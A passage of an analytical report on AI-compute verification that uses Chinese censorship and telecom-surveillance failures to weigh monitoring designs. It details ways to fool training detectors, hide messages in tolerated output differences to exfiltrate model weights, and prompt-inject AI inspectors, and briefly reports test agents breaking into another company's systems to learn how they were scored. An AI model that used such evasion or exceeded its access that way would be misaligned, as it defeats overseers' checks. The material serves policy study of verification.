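Copying all of this traffic for later inspection would be impractical. At full capacity, one day's traffic would take up 432 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). China's communications plan puts the country's advanced data storage at 540 exabytes in 2025.

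This is another reason for Cankaya's choice to tap only the links into and out of a group of servers. Suppose the 100,000 chips are answering users' questions, and each produces 1,000 four-byte pieces of text a second. The answers add up to 3.2 gigabits a second, less than 1% of what one of the cluster's ports can carry. Copies of the models and users' files, images and video would add a lot, but the total would still be tiny compared with the internal traffic.

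China made a similar choice when it put its filter at the border and left domestic traffic to companies. The drawback is similar too, because anyone monitoring the edge of a group of servers has to infer what happens inside from what goes in and comes out.

### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a reliable count of undeclared compute, meaning working chips that no regulator knows about. Outsiders can't yet agree on China's total compute. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports the official figure for the end of 2025 as 1.59 million petaflops, the same as the plan's 1,590 exaflops. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit calculations, but only about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit calculations, which an H100 does twice as fast. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies a total of around 2 million.

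ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without better information, the American government can't know how China is using or abusing compute. It recommends a know-your-customer scheme or something similar, and expresses hope that the government already has a credible secret estimate.

Nvidia's check on Megaspeed shows how a count could work. Investigators would add up the chips factories had shipped, then subtract those that owners could show inspectors and those that had been scrapped. The shipments should be fairly easy to add up, at least outside China, because there are so few manufacturers. Finding the chips would be much harder, and the count would soon be out of date because companies are buying new ones so quickly.

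If the count showed that fewer than 20,000 H100-equivalents were missing worldwide, the case for monitoring frontier training would be strong. Running at full speed, that many chips would need about two months to reach 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order. If the number missing were 290,000, the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling, their owners would have enough for 14 such runs at once. They would still have to bring the chips together and find the electricity without anyone noticing.

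Even a reassuring count could prove inadequate if a developer trained a leading model on small groups of chips scattered across hundreds of ordinary buildings, because inspectors could no longer rely on finding large sites. For models that people can already download, a count would have to be accurate to within a few dozen chips, which no government is likely to achieve.

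## Whether a monitor can tell what a workload is

An inspector who has found a working cluster still has to determine what it is computing. China's censors faced a similar problem when websites began encrypting their traffic, and their response shows how much a monitor can do with data it can't read.

### Filtering traffic without reading it

The Chinese filter could search almost any web request for a word such as "falun" until most websites adopted HTTPS in the 2010s, after which it could read only the site's name. According to Batke and Edelson, the censors for years let through whatever they couldn't read because they thought blocking all of it would do more harm than blocking none. They departed from that policy in 2020, when they banned encrypted site names.

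The Great Firewall blocks far fewer domains over HTTPS, which is encrypted, than over unencrypted HTTP. Hoang and Feamster (2024), in *Measuring the Great Firewall's Multi-layered Web Filtering Apparatus*, tested 1.02 billion domains over 20 months and found 943,000 blocked over HTTP but only 55,000 over HTTPS. Encryption can't fully explain the gap, because both filters can read the site's name, so the operators presumably keep a shorter blocklist for HTTPS.

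Some tools for getting around the filter encrypt everything from the first byte, so they reveal no site name. In November 2021, Anonymous, Bock and colleagues confirmed that China could detect and block this kind of traffic in real time. Encrypted data looks random, so about half of its bits are ones, while ordinary traffic usually contains readable text or long runs of zeros. The filter may block a connection unless its first packet looks like a familiar protocol, contains enough readable text, or has clearly more or fewer ones than random data would.

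In slides for the IRTF, an internet research body, Wu estimates from a university's traffic that this rule wrongly matches 0.6% of connections. The censors limit the damage by exempting 98% of foreign addresses and blocking only about 26% of matching connections to the rest. If innocent connections were spread evenly across addresses, these limits would reduce the share wrongly blocked to about 3 in 100,000. The rule is also easy to evade. If a tool puts "GET" and a space, the start of an ordinary web request, in front of its encrypted data, the filter will let it pass.

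Filtering by name causes over-blocking too. *How Great is the Great Firewall?* (2021) describes nine months of tests on an average of 411 million domains a day. The researchers found 311,000 domains censored through forged DNS answers and 41,000 harmless domains that matched the censors' patterns by accident.

### What each kind of record reveals

O'Gara and colleagues' *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) separates three things a monitor might want to know about AI chips: how much computing they did, what type of work it was, and whether a given workload had a particular property. Each requires more information than the one before. The table lists the main sources of information, starting with the least intrusive. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

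| What the monitor sees | What it can infer | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and hours | The most computing they could have done | What kind of work they did |
| Power draw | Whether the chips are probably training a model | What the model can do |
| Traffic patterns between servers | How the chips divide the work | What the data mean |
| Number of tokens for each request | How much computing the requests should have needed | What the text says |
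| Readable requests and answers | What a user asked and what the model answered | Whether the user means it |

The first row is less useful against a government than against a cloud customer. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a country is in effect a single customer and could divide a large training run into many small, innocent-looking jobs. According to the paper, traffic within a server probably would not help much either, since both training and inference spread work across neighbouring chips.

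Traffic between servers is easier to tap than traffic inside them. According to Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second, while the links inside a server carry terabytes and are very difficult to modify. But a tap farther from the chips captures less information about what they do. Most of the recent experiments have therefore tried to identify workloads from their power use.

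### Telling training from inference

Training and inference use power differently. In inference, data passes forward through the model. In training, the chips also work backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. They then update the model, which causes a brief dip in power because the update mostly moves data in and out of memory. In a large cluster, the chips also pause about once a second to exchange results, so the whole building's power use rises and falls regularly.

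*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that detects training from readings Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine chip models. The software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and mistook about 3% of the other work for training.

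They then spent five rounds trying to fool it with 20 families of tricks. The original detector, which had learned only from undisguised workloads, caught as little as 6% of the training disguised by one of the first tricks. It improved as it learned from each round. In the last round the evader could study the detector, and one trick was to train only while a copy of the detector did not flag the workload. A detector that had learned from similar attacks caught between 43% and 87% of the new ones.

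An operator who controls the chips could also falsify the readings they report. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping their own sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

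Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises. The best one trained only a small add-on to the model and mixed the updates with a lot of inference. The detector caught it 48–88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time after they added a rule to detect the dip in power. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%, so an operator who used them would need more chips or more time.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach. He recorded what permitted work looked like on one chip and flagged anything different, much as the Chinese filter lets through the traffic it recognises. In tests with a tiny model of 168 million parameters, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

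One false alarm every 8.8 hours is an excellent rate for one chip, but 100,000 chips with a sensor each would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for groups of chips that raised them together, since a big training run needs thousands of chips, but they might then miss a small hidden run.

The approach also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. Kimpson used 340 short samples to set the alarm threshold. Adding 18 samples of training to these made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely. The monitor raised no extra false alarms, so an inspector would have no sign that anything was wrong. An operator could add such samples by secretly training while the inspector made the recording.

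A single power meter for the whole building would be much simpler. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that identifies training by the rhythm of its power use. In five-minute checks, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. An operator could blur the rhythm by varying how much work the chips did between updates. The strongest version of this disguise escaped up to 73% of the checks, but the meter still detected 87% of such runs within a day. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the computing needed to train an equally good model by 93%.

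These results are encouraging, but nobody has tested the methods on a frontier cluster. The hardware experiments used between one and eight chips, and the results for a whole building come from a simulation. Some innocent work, such as processing a large batch of stored requests, also has a rhythm. Reinforcement learning could be a bigger problem, because the model learns from its own attempts at a task and so spends much of its training time producing text, as it does in inference. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings didn't include reinforcement learning.

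### Why power can't measure hidden computing

A power meter is much worse at measuring how much computing was done. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. An operator could do its declared work efficiently and use the saved energy for something else. The inspector would have to accept the total, because an honest operator could have used the same amount of energy by doing only the declared work less efficiently.

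Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much extra work an operator could hide from a power monitor on Nvidia A100 chips. The hidden work could equal at least 41% of the machine's capacity, and the paper's worst-case calculation puts the limit at 116%. The limit can exceed 100% because the hidden work can use a simpler number format that runs faster than the declared one. With every restriction they considered in place, including letting the inspector re-run the declared work, the limit fell to about 6%.

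A power meter could therefore help enforce a ban on training in a particular building, but it couldn't enforce a cap on total computing without other checks.

### Running the work again

A more precise way to check a workload is to repeat part of it. Shavit (2023) proposed doing this for training in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep matching copies of the model, along with the data and code. An inspector could later start from one copy, repeat the next stretch of training and check whether it produced the next saved copy.

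Storage is not the main obstacle. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 gigabytes. Keeping a copy from each of 100 consecutive training steps would need 81 terabytes, which is modest for a company with a frontier cluster.

The harder problem is that the same calculation can give slightly different answers. Chips round their results, so the order of addition can change the answer. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A server may change the order depending on how many requests it is handling, and over a long training run these differences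 add up.

An auditor who reruns an AI job can either accept small differences in the results or try to reproduce them exactly. *DiFR* (2025) uses statistical checks that accept small differences, which suits providers with different chips and software. But a dishonest provider could exploit the tolerance, for example by hiding messages in the model's answers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that an auditor can often reproduce an answer exactly if the operator has recorded enough about how the chips ran the job. The auditor doesn't need the same type of Nvidia chip, because software can imitate the original chip's rounding. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) similarly reproduces the arithmetic of AI chips on an ordinary processor.

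Training is harder to repeat exactly, because thousands of chips have to combine their results in the same order each time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that enforcing a fixed order slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips by 1.6–8.2%. For one common way of dividing a larger model among chips, the existing settings would cut communication speed by 64–89%, so engineers would need to write new software.

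Recomputation is practical for a small random sample, but the computer doing the checking needs the model and the user's request in readable form. Cankaya's treaty design therefore puts that computer in a sealed room.

### Proving the work without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the model or the data. The operator first commits to both cryptographically, so that it cannot change them later. It then has to pass mathematical tests at unpredictable points, which a false calculation would almost certainly fail. The verifier can usually check the proof in seconds without repeating the calculation.

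Producing the proof takes far longer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a system that takes more than 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over about 2,000 tokens. Another takes two to four minutes to prove a single step of fine-tuning (adjusting part of an existing model), about 1,000 times longer than the step itself. At that rate, proving a 60-day training run on the same chips would take about 164 years.

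Inference is improving faster. The company Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one chip, which is faster than most people read. The system handled only one conversation at a time, whereas commercial servers normally handle many at once.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove a finished model's test score, which avoids the computation needed to prove its training run. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves the model's score. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the main calculations took 131 seconds to prove. An auditor could use this to check that a model refuses dangerous requests, but the score wouldn't show how much computing or what data the developer used to train it.

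An earlier estimate suggested that proving a training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they could reduce the extra cost during training to 2–10% by recording commitments throughout the run and proving only random samples. Network taps would provide independent evidence, because otherwise a developer could invent consistent records of a run that never happened.

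A June 2026 estimate put a working prototype about three years away. The prototype would initially miss much of today's frontier training because it wouldn't cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the model for each token.

Recomputing inference is therefore the method closest to practical use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says that current methods appear able to prove which version of a model is running, but that many of the approaches discussed are not yet ready for use at scale.

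Even a perfect proof that the declared work took place doesn't show that the chips did nothing else. Power readings could help, since they can reveal undeclared training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests another check, in which the verifier confirms that most of a cluster's memory contains known data, such as random numbers, which leaves little room for a secret model.

### When most alarms are false

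Reading everything doesn't solve the problem either, because dangerous users are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a chatbot has a billion users and 1,000 of them are planning serious violence. An automatic screen reads every conversation. It catches 99% of the real threats and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else:

real threats flagged = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

other people flagged = 999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

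Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. The screen is very accurate by ordinary standards, but there are a million harmless users for every dangerous one, so even with a tiny error rate, false alarms far outnumber real ones. The next table shows two ways to improve the screen.

| Screen | Real threats flagged | Others flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
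| Wrongly flags 0.001% instead | 990 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Adds a second, equally accurate screen | 980 | 1,000 | 49% |

The second screen works this well only if its mistakes are unrelated to the first screen's. If both misread the same crime novelist's work, the second check doesn't help. A human reviewer may understand the novel better than software does, but is still reading the same text and so may make some of the same mistakes.

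A large company could have people review a million alarms. At ten minutes each, this would take roughly 90 people working for a year. OpenAI's reviewers were doing this kind of second check in the Tumbler Ridge case. Sending every alarm to the police would be indefensible, because about 999 in every 1,000 visits would be to someone who had planned nothing.

A censor can tolerate errors like these because they mostly hurt other people. When the Chinese filter blocks a harmless website, the user tries another one and the censor doesn't have to explain the block to anyone. The censor can also tolerate missing some forbidden traffic. Chinese officials do care when over-blocking hurts business, which is probably why they apply the rule for random-looking traffic to so few addresses.

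A treaty verifier has much less room for error. A single missed training run could produce the model that the treaty was meant to prevent, and a false accusation could lead the other side to withdraw. With the simulated power meter's 1% false-alarm rate, checking every five minutes, or 288 times a day, would produce about three false alarms per data centre each day. Kimpson and colleagues reduce this to roughly one false alarm per 1,000 data centres a day by combining the checks, though this slows the response.

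A verifier has one advantage over a company screening a billion users, because it watches far fewer sites and can investigate each alarm with a second method. If power readings indicated training, inspectors could ask the operator to account for those hours and re-run a sample of the declared work. The operator would then have a chance, before being accused of breaking the treaty, to show that it had only been processing a batch of stored requests.

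## Whether mandated access points stay secure

Intruders could still break into a monitor that recognised every forbidden workload. Opponents of mandated access expect them to find any opening the law creates. China has required monitoring equipment for long enough to test that prediction, and the United States has a comparable requirement for its phone networks. Equipment has failed in both countries, in several ways, so a design that prevents one kind of failure may not prevent another.

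### Green Dam

In 2009 the Chinese government ordered PC makers to include a filtering program, Green Dam Youth Escort, with every computer sold in the country from 1 July. The program's official purpose was to protect children from harmful material. Wolchok, Yao and Halderman (2009) found in *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System* that it also scanned for political phrases, including references to Falun Gong. It checked the websites a user visited and the text they typed in other programs, and could report what it found to the authorities.

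To check a web address, Green Dam copied it into a fixed amount of space in memory. An address too long for that space overwrote the adjacent memory, including the information that determines which instruction the computer runs next. Any website could therefore take control of a visitor's computer by sending the browser to a specially written long address. The attack worked in almost any browser because Green Dam inserted its own code into the programs that used the internet.

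Green Dam's update process was also vulnerable. The program fetched new blocklists over an unencrypted connection, and an overlong line in a list caused a similar error. If the user had turned on automatic updates, the program's maker, or someone impersonating the maker's server, could install anything on the computer.

Wolchok and colleagues found both flaws in less than 12 hours. The maker fixed the web address flaw within days, but the researchers found another in the corrected version in about an hour. The new version checked the length of the web address and of each line sent with it, but not their combined length.

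Instructions for attacking Green Dam were soon easy to find. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks computer attacks, warned that criminals might gain control of around 50 million machines. *An Analysis of the Green Dam Youth Escort Software*, by Li, Chan and colleagues, reports that the government then suddenly shelved the plan amid intense international media attention. Most of the computers the plan would have covered never received the program.

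Green Dam was unusually bad software, so it is weak evidence of how often competent engineers make such mistakes. It is stronger evidence about mandates, because the government's demand for the same program on every new PC by a fixed date turned careless programming into a national risk. A rule that every exported AI chip must run the same tracking software would create a similar risk, even if Nvidia's engineers are much more careful.

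### Wallbleed

The next failure, Wallbleed, was a flaw in the government's own equipment. It affected one of at least three systems that forge DNS answers at China's border. Fan, Sippe and colleagues studied it for more than two years (*Wallbleed*, 2025).

In a DNS query, the length of each part of a name comes before the part itself, so a computer sends rsf.org as 3, "rsf", 3, "org". The researchers changed the second 3 to 32. The filtering device didn't check whether the query was long enough to contain 32 more characters, so it read past the end of the query into its own memory and copied what was there into the forged answer. This query leaked 29 bytes of memory, and others leaked up to 125.

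Anyone who could send a packet across the border could read fragments of traffic from the devices without a password. Fan and colleagues sent 100 queries a second for two years and collected 5.1 billion responses. About 2 million contained the label for a web cookie, which can keep a user logged in to a site. Another 26,900, or about 37 a day, contained a label that normally comes before a password. An attacker could not choose whose data to read, because the devices held most traffic for only a second or so and each response revealed a random fragment.

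Researchers who ran a scan in August 2023 found that the flaw affected traffic to 242 million internet addresses, in every region of China. At least 6,800 of these addresses were probably outside the country, on routes that crossed Chinese networks. The scan measured how many addresses were at risk, not how many people lost data. The researchers deleted what they had collected, but nobody knows who else was collecting such data. Two other researchers found the flaw independently in 2023, and a similar one had been public since 2010.

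The devices acted only on DNS queries, but their memory also contained fragments of email and web traffic. A monitoring device can hold much more data than it needs, and its operators may not realise this until the data leaks.

The operators' first repair, completed in November 2023, missed a variation of the same technique. They fixed that in March 2024, before the researchers had reported the flaw. The researchers had delayed reporting it so they could study it.

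The faulty devices read copies of the traffic, so a crash would probably not have interrupted anyone's connection. But reading copies did not keep the traffic secret, because the devices could also send replies.

### The August 2025 outage

On 20 August 2025, China's border filter broke almost every encrypted web connection between China and the rest of the world for about 74 minutes. Encrypted websites normally use port 443, a number in each packet that identifies the kind of service it is for. The filter sent forged resets to connections on that port, whatever their destination. *Analysis of the GFW's Unconditional Port 443 Block on August 20, 2025* (Wu, 2025) reports that the other common ports tested still worked.

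Users noticed first, and their reports came just in time for Wu to take measurements. In one test from Beijing, the forged resets arrived about 7 milliseconds after the computer tried to connect. The foreign server's genuine reply arrived after 121 milliseconds, when the connection had already closed. Since the reply got through, the device was probably reading copies of the traffic, as most of the border filter does. A device that can send packets can cut off a country without sitting in the path of its traffic.

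Nobody outside the system knows what caused the outage. Known devices send three identical resets, but the resets sent during the outage contained numbers that rose by one each time. Wu concludes that they came from either an unknown device or a known one in a new or misconfigured state. CircleID's *China Temporarily Cuts Itself Off From the Global Internet* reports that the outage interrupted Apple and Tesla services that rely on foreign servers, and that no politically sensitive event explained it. A mistake is the most likely explanation for such a broad and brief block, though a test is also possible.

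The outage suggests that a remote off switch for AI chips would be risky even if no intruder ever reached it, because a wrong setting could stop every chip the switch controlled.

### Salt Typhoon

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires American phone companies to build their networks so that they can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024 investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several of these companies.

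According to TechTarget, the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the intrusions that autumn, and the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, confirmed its report in a joint statement the following month. The agencies said hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They said the hackers had also copied some information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders.

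Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) reports that most of the people whose records Chinese hackers took from telecom carriers were probably in the Washington area. The hackers also targeted particular people to read their texts and listen to their calls. These included officials from both presidential campaigns, according to The Record. Investigators had been working on the case since late spring, but in December they said the hackers probably still had access. Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers* reports that investigators later found that the wider campaign had reached more than 80 countries.

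Salt Typhoon is mixed evidence that access built for the police also lets in spies, though it is often treated as proof. A senior FBI official said in Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) that the wiretap systems were only one of several targets. According to Cybersecurity Dive, officials saw no new techniques, only the use of existing weaknesses in the networks. These accounts don't show that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems, and phone companies would keep call records for billing even without CALEA.

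Still, the mandate made the break-in worse because the wiretap systems concentrated information about court-ordered wiretaps inside companies whose ordinary security was poor. A foreign intelligence service could use that information to learn which of its agents American investigators were watching.

### Which faults could recur in AI monitoring

These failures involved different parts of a monitoring system, and each has an equivalent in proposals for AI.

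| Case | What failed | Where AI monitoring could fail in the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Green Dam | Compulsory code on users' machines | Tracking or licensing software on chips |
| Wallbleed | A device that read hostile input and could reply | Network taps and audit computers |
| August 2025 outage | Power to interrupt connections | Off switches and gateways in the path of traffic |
| Salt Typhoon | Stored records and access to readable content | Cloud companies' records, chat transcripts and audit archives |

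Company-based monitoring is most vulnerable to a break-in like Salt Typhoon's. A spy would find a list of customers and chip-hours useful, but Dean and Larsen's workload log would also include many users' conversations.

Cankaya's network-tap design avoids Green Dam's problem because it needs no monitoring code on the AI chips. It also reduces the risk of a leak like Wallbleed, because the taps never interpret packet contents and the monitored company can check everything the taps send. The company would notice any extra data, though perhaps only after some had left.

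The verifier's questions enter the audit room through a one-way optical link, which has a laser only at the sending end and a receiver only at the other. The company can also watch the link for light travelling the wrong way. A device with Wallbleed's flaw could not leak anything back through such a link.

The audit computers are harder to secure because they have to reassemble files, run AI models and use software that the two sides will keep updating. Cankaya accepts that this gives hackers more to attack, and that leaking even a few bits to the verifier could matter. The design therefore compares results from at least three sets of computers from different suppliers, one trusted by the company, one by the verifier and one by a third party.

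Each side could also split the work between a simple computer and a fast one. The simple computer would hold the answer the company claims its model gave. The fast computer would receive only the question and rerun the model, so a hacker who controlled it wouldn't know which answer to fake.

These precautions fail if all the computers have the same flaw, so the computers can't share much code. The design also can't rely on secrecy, since China couldn't keep its own firewall's documents secret. DomainTools studied more than 7,000 leaked files. Cankaya has published the design and invites people to find mistakes in it.

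### A gateway that can interrupt traffic

A passive tap only copies traffic, so it can't stop a dishonest company from hiding messages in it. The company can write a message into packet header fields that senders fill in freely, or encode it in the gaps between packets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes removing these signals with a gateway that every packet must pass through. The gateway overwrites those header fields with random numbers and sends the packets on a fixed schedule.

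If one side chose the random numbers alone, it could use them to send a hidden message, so both sides contribute. Each side commits to a number without revealing it. Both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. The result is random if at least one of the numbers is truly random and stays secret until the reveal.

The gateway sits in the path of the traffic, so a fault could cut off a data centre, much as the 2025 fault cut off China's encrypted web traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect operators to split the traffic among many smaller gateways, perhaps one for every few thousand chips. One broken gateway would then affect only part of the site, but a bad update could still break all of them at once.

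Stored data is a bigger weakness. The gateway would preferably sit inside the data centre, where traffic is no longer encrypted. The company must keep everything the gateway hashes for as long as the agreement requires. The verifier never holds this archive, but a hacker who broke into the company could find years of users' conversations there. Encrypting the archive and keeping the keys elsewhere would reduce the danger but not remove it, because auditors need to read some of the data.

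*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, also from 2026, proposes recording commitments to encrypted traffic, which limits what the recording device can reveal. The company would still have to show that an approved calculation could have produced a randomly chosen output.

Cankaya points out that police wiretapping already uses network taps, including one company's CALEA equipment at roughly 100 American service providers. This is good evidence that taps are practical, but weaker evidence that monitoring is safe, because police wiretaps have to deliver readable communications, while a spy would learn very little from a stream of hashes.

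### Seals and secrets on the chip

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and argues that they should be tamper-evident, not perfectly tamper-proof. Nuclear inspectors apply a similar standard when they seal equipment. A determined government can break a seal, but the inspector will see that it was broken.

This standard suits a treaty, since a cheating government wants to avoid detection. It offers less protection against theft, because a broken seal can't recover a stolen model. Someone also has to check the seals soon enough for the discovery to matter.

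Even the on-chip meter that counts calculations is hard to protect. The cheapest approach would use the performance counters already in Nvidia's H100, but these were designed for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them. Another design scatters 10,000 security blocks of 40,000 transistors each across the chip, which would use only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but no single protective casing would cover them. A separate processor in a sealed casing would be easier to protect, but one successful attack on it would defeat the whole system.

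Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including on-chip meters, are the least developed. According to an estimate cited in the review, developing them would take 18 months to four years, and it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

Location checks also depend on a secret key that someone might extract from the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying each chip by its physical characteristics instead. In small tests, this method correctly recognised up to 100% of chips. A regulator would need to know whether it still works with hundreds of thousands of chips, and after years of wear.

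### What remains untested

Nobody has built the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits, more than 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits a second, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. Specialists still have to test the whole system, including the building around it, by attacking it. Engineers also have to work out how to install and power the taps securely, and how to deliver an alarm when the two sides' equipment disagrees.

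The largest known leak is in the AI model's answers, where a dishonest company could hide data in the small differences that an auditor tolerates. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape notice. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model could be copied out of the building in about 2.3 days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is answering users and the company controls all the answers. Reproducing the answers exactly would prevent most of this leakage.

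Faked breakdowns would leak much less. If a company chose when each of 96 daily answers appeared to fail, it could send only about a thousand bits a day.

### When the monitored system is an AI

People write the tools that get web traffic past China's filter, but an AI system might look for a way past its monitor without anyone telling it to. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, apparently to learn how the test was scored, according to the independent evaluator METR.

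The gateway's designers assume the company is the one trying to cheat. But a model could use the same hidden channels without the company knowing. The company would then have its own reason to want the monitor to work, which could make it more willing to share evidence. Random audits would be less reliable, however, because they deter governments through fear of getting caught. A model might not care about a treaty's penalties, and an audit that caught it afterwards could be too late.

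The monitor may also depend on AI. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors to judge whether a model's answers show a forbidden use, since simple software can't reliably understand context. The monitored model could hide instructions to the inspector in its answers, a trick called prompt injection. As with Wallbleed, the danger arises because the device has to interpret hostile input. A network tap with fixed logic doesn't interpret the text, so hidden instructions can't influence it.

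One proposed AI inspector can answer only true, false, unsure or error. This would greatly limit the secrets it could leak if a model manipulated it, but a single wrong answer could still clear a forbidden workload.

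## Whether monitoring stays within its purpose, and who controls it

Securing a monitoring system against intruders doesn't restrain the people who run it. Opponents of mandated access expect governments to find new uses for a monitoring system once it exists. They can cite many examples from China, including an attack on foreign websites launched from its network border and police databases that track the government's critics. But some of these uses were intended from the start, so not all of them are evidence that a system's purpose changes over time.

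### The Great Cannon

In March 2015 a flood of web requests hit GreatFire.org, a group that used rented Amazon servers to help people in China reach blocked websites. The group also kept two pages on GitHub, a code-sharing site. GitHub encrypts its traffic, so the border filter couldn't block those pages without blocking the whole site. China had once done that, but lifted the block within two days, after Chinese programmers objected.

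*China's Great Cannon* (2015), a report from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, traced the attack to equipment at China's border. When someone in Taiwan, for example, opened a web page with an advertisement from the Chinese search company Baidu, the browser asked a Baidu server in China for a script, a small program that displays the advertisement. The equipment let most of these requests through, but in tests it discarded 1.75% of them and sent back its own script, which made the browser bombard GreatFire's sites with requests.

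The people whose browsers took part had only visited an ordinary page. In a sample of GreatFire's records covering 20 hours, 16.6 million requests came from about 13,000 addresses, two-thirds of them in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Only 18 requests came from mainland China, as one would expect if the equipment tampered with traffic as it crossed the border.

Citizen Lab named the equipment the Great Cannon and showed that it was separate from the Great Firewall. Most of the firewall's devices read copies of the traffic, so a website's real reply normally arrives after the forged one. In this attack, the real reply never arrived. When the researchers sent the same request again, Baidu answered as if it had never received the first one, so something in the path must have removed the first request.

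The two systems are closely related, however. Citizen Lab found both on the same link at China Telecom, and again at China Unicom, using the same counter method that other researchers used to map the filter in 2011. The forged packets from both systems had the same odd numbering, which suggests shared code.

Citizen Lab calls the evidence that the Chinese government operated the Great Cannon "compelling". A private attacker is unlikely to have had equipment on the border links of two state-owned providers, and China's internet regulator had called the target group anti-Chinese. Chinese officials deflected questions. *An Analysis of China's "Great Cannon"* (Marczak, Weaver and colleagues) reports that a Chinese news article then denied the accusation outright, and that censors removed the denial.

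Nobody outside the government knows which agency was responsible. Unverified leaks suggest that a centre close to the industry ministry developed the firewall, and the same centre may have developed the Great Cannon. There is no good evidence that the police ministry or its Golden Shield was involved.

The attack was fairly crude. In traffic records from an American laboratory, Marczak and colleagues found a forged script with a typing error in the target's address, which suggests someone entered it by hand. Amazon's servers still answered more than 99% of the laboratory's connections, but the attack disrupted GitHub and was very expensive for GreatFire. Another researcher's logs recorded similar attacks a year earlier.

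The Great Cannon's operators could have done more harm with a simple change of settings, by sending malicious software to a chosen person whenever that person's computer made an unencrypted request to a server in China. Citizen Lab saw no sign that they did this. It pointed out that American and British intelligence agencies had used a similar tool, QUANTUM, so authoritarian governments are not the only ones tempted to do this.

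The Great Cannon looked at only a few addresses and the first piece of data in each connection, so it would have been poor at censorship. Whoever built it wanted a weapon and put it where the state already had access to the traffic. The passive splitter in Cankaya's design couldn't be used as such a weapon because it can't send anything of its own. But limiting one device doesn't stop someone from installing another beside it, as happened with the second filter in Henan. An inspector would therefore have to guard the room as well as examine the equipment.

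### Police databases and the people in them

The Golden Shield's databases were clearly useful for ordinary policing. In *China's Adaptive Approach to the Information Counter-Revolution*, Mattis (2011) describes a ministry that wanted to use them to prevent trouble as well as solve crimes. About a decade earlier, it had created a domestic intelligence department to collect early warnings of threats to stability. Because the government counted protest as such a threat, the work of preventing crime largely overlapped with that of preventing dissent.

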